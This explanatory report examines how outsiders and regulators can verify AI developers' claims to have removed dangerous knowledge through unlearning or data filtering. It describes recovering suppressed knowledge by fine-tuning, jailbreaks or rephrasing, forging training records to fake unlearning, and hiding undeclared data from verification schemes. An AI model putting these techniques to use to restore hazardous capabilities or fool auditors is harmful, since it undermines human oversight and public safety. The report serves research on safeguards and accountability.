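A relearning test can distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that only fails to show it. The test trains the model further on text about the subject and measures how quickly it improves. A model that has lost the knowledge has to learn the subject again, so it should improve about as slowly as one that never saw it, while a model whose knowledge was only hidden needs much less training, which only has to undo the hiding.

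The most telling version of this test trains the model further on text unrelated to the topic. A model cannot learn virology from articles about football, so if its virology score jumps after training on them, it must already have had the knowledge. In the Deep Ignorance study, this happened with circuit breaking but not with filtering.

Studies from 2024, cited by Shilov and colleagues, had already found that supposedly unlearned knowledge came back after hostile fine-tuning, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, jailbreaks, or simply rephrasing the question.

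Newer experiments compare unlearning directly with filtering and isolation. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on a mixture that was half biology, and measured how many biology tokens each model needed before it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens. The model trained with only biology articles filtered out needed 85 million. The models trained with selective gradient masking and with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles each needed 92 million.

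The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, based on the share that Shilov and colleagues report. An attacker therefore needed about two-thirds that much biology data to undo filtering or masking, and less than a tenth as much to undo RMU.

These counts are only useful for comparing methods within the same study. Glarou and Jaggi needed about 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering in a larger model, which is less than Shilov and colleagues used in a single step of fine-tuning, so the two teams evidently trained in very different ways. Filtering took more text to undo than RMU each time, but the ratio was about seven for Shilov and colleagues and only 1.5 in Rathi and Radford's largest models when the filter worked on whole documents.

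Roland and colleagues ran a similar test on 800-million-parameter models with another unlearning method, MaxEnt. Its effect nearly vanished after a small amount of further training on the removed subjects, and they concluded that MaxEnt suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. Their filtered models and GRAM models both resisted the further training well.

A model can pass a relearning test for reasons other than the knowledge having been removed. Shilov and colleagues worried that masking looked durable only because it had made their model slightly worse in general, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly. They compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, so that all were equally good at general text. Masking was then about as durable as the weaker filter. A more skilful attacker might also find a faster way to recover the knowledge. The test can show that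 a claim of removal is false, but passing it only shows that one attempt at recovery failed.

### Why the weights cannot prove that data was removed

Instead of asking what a model knows, a regulator might ask a developer to prove that one particular document no longer has any influence on it. Privacy law raises this question when people withdraw consent for the use of their data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no one can answer it by inspecting the weights. Their argument goes like this:

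1. Many researchers count a document as unlearned if the model's weights are ones that training without the document could have produced.
2. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, and moves the weights according to the average.
3. Only the average matters, so a different batch that leaves out the document can produce almost exactly the same step.
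4. A developer can therefore go through the training record and replace every batch that contained the document. The new record leads to the same final weights and never mentions the document.
5. The same weights now fit two histories, one with the document and one without. Neither the weights nor the saved versions from along the way can show which history is true.

A developer could thus change nothing, write a new record and say that it had unlearned the document. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

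Step 3 rests on the mathematics of averages. Suppose that the examples come from a common source, that σ² measures how much their individual updates vary, and that a batch holds *b* examples. The chance that a batch's average differs from the overall average by ε or more is then at most:

σ² ÷ (*b* × ε²)

If σ² ÷ ε² is 50, a batch of 1,000 examples has at most a 5% chance of straying ε or more from the overall average, and a batch of 10,000 has at most a 0.5% chance. Two separate batches of 1,000 will both stay closer than that at least 90% of the time, and their updates will then be close to each other. Larger batches make forging easier because they are more likely to stay close to the average.

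Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They searched at random for batches to replace those containing a chosen image. With batches of 1,000, the substitutes reproduced the training steps to within about one part in a million, measured as distance between the weights. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the errors were larger but still under one part in ten thousand.

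Later researchers doubt that forging would fool a careful inspector. Rerunning a training step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so an inspector has to accept small errors, and a forgery has to stay within that margin. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing forgeries that replaced whole batches left errors several orders of magnitude larger than normal hardware differences, but replacing only one example in a batch of 2,000 sometimes left errors close to normal. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a mathematical result that data not engineered for the purpose has a vanishingly small chance of being a suitable substitute.

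These replies weaken the practical threat, but they don't help an inspector who has only the final weights, because catching a forger requires the training record. The argument also applies to filtering, since nobody can prove from a model's weights that a certain paper was missing from its training data.

The result matters less for weapons knowledge than for privacy. Thudi and colleagues' proof assumes that the substitute documents come from the same source as the ones they replace. A developer claiming to have removed all of virology would need virology-free batches that changed the weights exactly as the virology documents did, and there is no reason to think such batches exist. Even if they did, the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, so two models with identical weights would be equally dangerous whatever data they were trained on.

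An inspector can still check whether the developer ran a particular algorithm on particular data. Thudi and colleagues think this is the only kind of unlearning claim that can be audited, and they suggest using cryptographic methods to check the computations. They warn that the inspector would also need to control where the data came from, because otherwise the developer could run the algorithm on forged batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes one attempt to prevent this, a method that stops the developer from choosing the batches and flags examples that are too similar to the deleted data.

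Testers can also check the knowledge directly by trying to bring it back, and for that they don't need to know how it left.

### Which tests outsiders can run

Outsiders can run the weaker relearning tests on some closed models, but the informative comparisons need the developer.

| Test | Access needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question in other words or another language | Ordinary use | Refusals and screening programs block many questions |
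| Train further on unrelated text, then test | A fine-tuning service | Many developers do not offer one for their strongest models |
| Train further on the removed topic, then test | A fine-tuning service that accepts such text | The developer would probably reject the text |
| Compare with the model before removal | The developer | Only the developer has that version |
| Compare with a model that never saw the topic | The developer | Someone has to pay for another training run |

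Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text is the best outside test. It requires no dangerous material, so the developer has little reason to block the training data, though the developer may still screen the questions asked afterwards. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, but the result still counts, because a model that refused before and answers correctly afterwards had the knowledge all along, and the claim of removal is false. A strong model could work out a few answers from related science, so testers should look for a large jump in score rather than one or two extra points.

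If training the model through the service didn't change its answers, that would be much weaker evidence than a change, because the service may allow only light training or the screening programs may still be blocking the answers. An outsider could therefore refute a developer's claim this way but could hardly confirm it.

Results from training on the topic itself are harder to interpret without a comparison. If a model's virology improves after training on virology papers, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned something new. The tester needs to know how fast a model that never had the knowledge would improve, and nobody outside the company has such a model of the same size and design. The developer could supply one, or at least let a tester train the model with refusals removed and screening switched off.

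### Removal claims compared with filtering claims

The evidence for filtering is stronger than the evidence for unlearning. In the open studies that tested both, filtered models needed more further training than unlearned models to acquire the dangerous knowledge. A low score on a test of that knowledge is also stronger evidence after filtering, because unlearning trains the model to score low and filtering does not. Methods that disrupt a topic, such as circuit breaking, have one advantage over filtering, in that they also work against dangerous text in the prompt.

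So far, isolating dangerous knowledge during training looks about as durable as filtering the data, and it works better when data is mislabeled. But the researchers tested models with at most 5 billion parameters, and they mostly measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help someone do harm. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with filtered models.

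A developer that removes knowledge from a finished model has less excuse for publishing no figures than one that filters training data. Measuring a filter's effect requires training a second model on unfiltered data, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. A developer measuring unlearning only has to test the model before and after, then again after some further training on unrelated text. Anthropic may not have had a clean version of Opus 4.7 from before the removal, since it says it experimented during training. It could still have reported how far the model's hacking scores fell below what its general ability would predict, as Meta did for Muse Spark in biology and chemistry.

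## Checking claims with inside access: proofs, auditors, courts and regulators

The developer of a closed model holds the raw corpus, the filter's code, the logs of what the filter deleted and the record of the training run, while outsiders who query the model have to guess at what these contain. With these records, a competent engineer could rerun the filter on a sample and search the remaining documents for dangerous ones. The hard part is giving someone trustworthy access to the records, or proving something about them without showing them.

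| Route | What the checker sees | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the training data | A cryptographic record, and in some methods the data too | The data claim, for documents the checker thinks to look for |
| Proof of a test score | Only the score | Part of the knowledge claim |
| Secure hardware | A signed record of which software ran | The process claim |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Potentially all four claims |
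| Court order | The corpus, under tight restrictions | The process and data claims |
| European Commission | Technical documents and, on request, the model | The process claim, and the capability claim through testing |
| California's attorney general | Evidence from a lawsuit | Whether a specific public statement was false |

### Committing to a dataset

A *hash* is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer that publishes the hash of its training set keeps the data secret but cannot later pass off another dataset as the original.

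The hash alone doesn't show that the developer trained its model on that dataset. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to connect the two:

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a random number of its choosing, and hashes the result. This gives a *seed*, a number that drives a random-number generator.
2. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the documents.
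3. The developer trains the model and saves *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. Later, it gives a checker the data, the code and the checkpoints.
5. The checker recomputes the seed from the data and confirms that the starting weights and the order match.
6. The checker tests how well each checkpoint predicts the documents that supposedly came just before it. Models predict text unusually well right after training on it, and the effect then fades, so the right documents should stand out at the right checkpoint.
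7. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the checker repeats it and compares the resulting weights.

This blocks the forgery that Thudi and colleagues described, in which a developer rewrites its training record to leave a document out. Removing one document changes the seed, which reshuffles the remaining documents, so the old checkpoints no longer match the new order.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Their new tests sampled 1% of the data and needed about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, not counting any stretches of training the checker had to repeat.

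The method is weakest against the lie that matters most for filtering. A developer that falsely claims to have removed virology data can declare a clean dataset, train on it, and also train on some undeclared virology papers. The test in step 6 cannot find these papers, because the checker doesn't know which documents to test.

Repeating the training exposes undeclared data if the checker repeats the right part. In one experiment, the researchers added undeclared code equal to 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens, and the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of text in a few segments would escape detection, so their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

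The same goes for dangerous papers, which can matter in small amounts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of biology papers and restored much of what their filter had removed. Those tokens would make up 0.003% of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the developer doesn't know the data in advance. The developer must trust the checker with its data, weights and code, and the checker needs suitable hardware. Results differ slightly between chips, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, obtained by recording how the trainer's chip rounded numbers. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters.

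### Checking that a document was not used

A filtering claim is mostly a claim that certain data was absent from training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifying that a developer had *not* trained on a given dataset as a problem for future research. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) described a system that can check this for some models.

Their software runs alongside training. At every update it records a hash of the batch of data, a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the training program's internal state. It links each record to the one before, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. It also repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in their tests, to confirm that the declared data produced the recorded change in the weights. A checker can then ask whether a particular document is in the record.

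Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It caught undeclared additions far more reliably than the method from 2023.

Very small additions could still go undetected. If a random 1% of updates is repeated, a developer that used undeclared text in 300 updates would escape detection about 5% of the time, and one that used it in only ten updates about 90% of the time. Repeating more updates makes detection more likely but takes more computing.

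The system relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or tamper with it. That is a strong assumption for a company with highly skilled engineers. The search also matches text, so it would miss a paraphrase of a forbidden paper. The system cannot certify anything about a model that outsiders can reach only through an API, the interface through which programs send it questions, so a closed developer would have to show its weights and records to someone.

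### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents a way to prove, without revealing either the model or the dataset, that a developer trained one on the other. This would be ideal for a company that treats its training data as a trade secret.

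The obstacle is the computing required. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), that method needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. Language models are harder still. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of light fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $100 billion.

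Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, so nearly all the computing falls on the developer. Some of that work comes from accounting for every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia and colleagues note that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and can run on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

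*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids most of this computation by not proving the training steps. Its method ties a model to a dataset that some authority has signed, such as a hospital's records, and can produce a proof in under a second. But the paper describes the guarantee as statistical evidence that the model must have been exposed to the approved data. That doesn't show what other data the model was exposed to, which is what someone checking a filter wants to know.

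In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose an approach for very large models that needs less computation. The developer would publish hashes of the dataset, the model's design and the starting weights, and further hashes during training. A device belonging to the auditor would record the traffic between the developer's machines, so that the developer could not fabricate a training run. Afterwards the auditor would pick training steps at random, and the developer would prove only those.

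They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working demonstration is about three years away. They list thirteen unsolved problems. One is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes the changes to the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has done this, presumably meaning with the exact arithmetic that chips use, since fine-tuning proofs already cover a simplified version. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

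Liang and colleagues propose that developers prove a model's test scores instead of anything about its training data. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the finished weights, which prevents it from swapping models later. An auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, and the developer then proves what the model scored on them. In their experiments, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof took under half a second.

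A proof of a model's test score could be more useful for checking filtering than a proof about documents. An auditor could send unpublished virology questions to a company and learn the model's score without access to the model. But a low score would be as ambiguous as one on any other test. The auditor would also need proof that customers are using the same model.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware also signs a measurement of the software it loaded, which a remote checker can verify against the chipmaker's keys. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia now extends this protection to its AI chips and to the connections between them.

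Training a large model this way is difficult on older equipment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside the widely available processor-based versions as "often impractical", and proposes running the heavy computation on ordinary chips while the sealed area rechecks random pieces of it.

Filtering takes so little computing that a developer could run just the filter in secure hardware. The hardware would then sign a statement that the program had produced the filtered corpus from the original, identifying each corpus by its hash. This would come close to fully proving the process claim, but no developer has announced doing it. A zero-knowledge proof of the same job would be much less practical. Running the Deep Ignorance classifier took about 0.25% as much computing as training, so at a thousandfold overhead the proof would take about two and a half times as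 much as the training run did.

Secure hardware requires trust in the chipmaker. Namazi and colleagues also point out that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from it through *side channels*, such as timing. The bigger gap for a checker is that the signed statement covers only the filtering. The developer would still have to show that it trained the model on the filtered corpus and nothing else.

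### Why proof of the data is not proof of safety

At best, these methods can establish which data a developer used. Someone still has to decide whether those data are dangerous, which can't be done from a hash.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to make the judgement part of the proof. The developer would promise that a public classifier would flag no more than a certain share of its training documents, and would prove this on a random sample during training.

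A random sample with no flagged documents is weak evidence of filtering unless the sample is large. In the hypothetical corpus from earlier, 100,000 of the 1 billion documents were dangerous before filtering. If the classifier flags none of 30,000 randomly chosen documents, the checker can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the whole corpus, or 100,000 documents. That limit is no lower than the number of dangerous documents before filtering. To show that fewer than 5,000 remained, the developer would need a sample of about 600,000 with none flagged.

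Running a classifier over the training data would reveal little if the developer had already filtered the data with the same classifier. The data would pass automatically, because everything the classifier flags would be gone, and any dangerous documents left would be ones it misses. To check the developer's claim, the checker would need a different classifier or people to read samples.

The knowledge claim would remain open too, since models can sometimes infer facts that no training document states.

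### What auditors have examined

An auditor with full access would not need this cryptography. The auditor could read samples of what the filter deleted and kept, run the filter on new text, compare the logs with the engineers' accounts, and test a helpful-only version of the finished model. The auditor could also test any smaller paired models the company had trained.

There is no public sign that anyone has done this for a commercial model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive access to training data. The deepest access they knew of was API testing, some private documents, the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions of the model, one staff interview and private assurances from companies about specific claims.

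The evaluation group METR has come closest to auditing a developer's safety arguments in general. It reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026), and it also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating AI research (METR, 2026). Neither review covered biological or chemical weapons, where a hazardous-data filter would matter most.

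In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) made a recommendation about training data filtering. The recommendation probably concerned text that might teach a model to deceive its overseers, but it shows that a reviewer with inside access can recommend improvements to a filter. Anthropic could invite the same kind of review for biology.

The nearest thing to an inspection of a company's data controls was a review by one of the company's own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check a draft risk report against them. The 24-minute review found the section it checked candid on the whole, but noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out had failed repeatedly and that some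 evaluations had leaked into the training data.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing that criticism. The episode also suggests that a process claim can fail without any intent to deceive. A company can build an exclusion mechanism, believe that it works and describe it accurately, while the excluded material gets in anyway. An outsider reading the system card could not have known. But a developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and the leaked material in this case was evaluations, not weapons documents.

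Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They also note that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, so a clean audit report on a filter would be much better evidence that the company wasn't careless than that it wasn't lying.

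Still, a useful audit of a filter is possible now. Brundage and colleagues describe a "low-tech pathway" in which auditors work on company devices, in a controlled room, under confidentiality agreements. This would address most of the reasons developers give for silence about their filters.

They warn against letting companies certify themselves, citing the Boeing 737 MAX. US regulators had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Developers' claims about filtering are currently self-certified.

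### Inspection by court order

Plaintiffs in copyright cases have already inspected closed training sets, because a court can order a company to hand over evidence. In lawsuits that authors brought against OpenAI in California, the two sides agreed in September 2024 that the authors' representatives could examine the training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection, but could not copy the data.

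In a separate case in New York, *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines the company provided. In a letter to the court in November 2024, their lawyers said their team had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the publishers could not use it to show where their articles had ended up. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change the publishers had requested.

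These inspections show that outsiders can examine a frontier developer's corpus without its contents becoming public. The work is slow and easily disrupted, even for well-funded plaintiffs who know exactly which texts to look for.

Courts can also establish facts that a company is unlikely to disclose in a system card. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

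A lawsuit about a hazardous-data filter would more likely come from a regulator, or from investors or customers who say a false safety statement misled them, than from anyone claiming to own the data. Authors can sue because they own their books, but nobody has a comparable claim to the dangerous parts of virology. If such a case reached the exchange of evidence, experts could use existing inspection methods to check whether the filter ran and what dangerous data it missed.

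### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to write two documents about their training data, only one of which is public.

The technical documentation required by Article 53 of the EU AI Act is more useful for checking a filter than the public summary of training data. It is private, but the company must give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, it must cover where the data came from, how the company obtained and selected them, "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", and measures to detect unsuitable data sources. A company that filtered out CBRN material should therefore have a description of the filter on file. The annex does not clearly require figures on how well the filter worked, so a company could comply and still leave regulators unable to judge its effect.

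The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model through an API or by other technical means, request source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that breaks the rules, or gives misleading answers to a request, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

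The Commission could use these powers to settle the process claim, and it could test the capability claim by having experts question a helpful-only model. To check the data claim, it would have to argue that it needs access to the corpus, which the Act does not mention by name. Any answers would mostly stay confidential, so the public might learn the outcome only if the Commission took action.

The other document is the public summary of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its template, which has sections on the model, the data sources and how the data was processed. It has no field for dangerous but legal science, as GPT-6 Astra's summary showed. The summary's main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Companies must publish summaries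 for models released since August 2025, and have until August 2027 for older ones.

### How companies have filled in the public summary

Compliance started slowly. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 by a later count on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It had graded 64 and was still evaluating the other 16. It also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

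Each summary gets one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. Small developers did best and the leading laboratories did badly:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
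| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These grades are a poor guide to filtering, because only 17 of the assessment's 242 measures concern data processing and a developer could get top marks without mentioning pathogens. They do show that most large companies give as little detail as they can in a document the law requires, so it is unsurprising that they disclose so little about filtering when nothing compels them to.

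Muse Spark's entry is the most interesting because Meta's launch post had credited filtering for the model's refusals. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) has two sentences on the subject. Meta writes that it used "several curation methodologies such as cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" and that it takes proactive measures to keep out illegal content. It names no filtering method or filtered subject, and it entered "N/A" in the optional box for further information on data processing. The summary does not list the filter from the launch post as a safety measure.

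Meta says it released Muse Spark in the EU on 8 April 2026 but collected training data up to June 2026, so it presumably kept training the model after the launch. If so, what Meta said in April about filtering may not cover the data it added later, and readers can't tell from the summary whether it does.

Meta sends readers to other pages for details of its web crawlers and the sites they visited. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) advises companies against this and says that a summary should itself contain all the relevant information. It also suggests improvements to the template, such as better guidance on what each field should contain, but not a field for hazardous material. Adding one would be a small change. Companies could use it to state whether they filtered for CBRN content, what share of documents they removed and whether they had measured the effect.

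The AI Accountability Lab cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether companies' summaries comply. The investigation could lead to fuller summaries, but under the present template the added detail would mostly be about copyright and data sources.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California penalises some false statements about filters, though it does not require companies to describe them. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

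The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A claim such as "we removed CBRN material from the training data" would therefore probably count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, and it could break the law if the company had never run the filter.

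But the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ran a poor filter and believed it worked would probably be exempt, so the rule applies mainly to the process claim. The rule gives companies another reason to stay vague, which is a perverse result for a transparency law.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation. That is a weak deterrent for companies of this size, which would probably worry more about the evidence a lawsuit could bring out, including filter logs and internal messages. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and an engineer who worked on the data would know better than any outside tester whether the filter ran.
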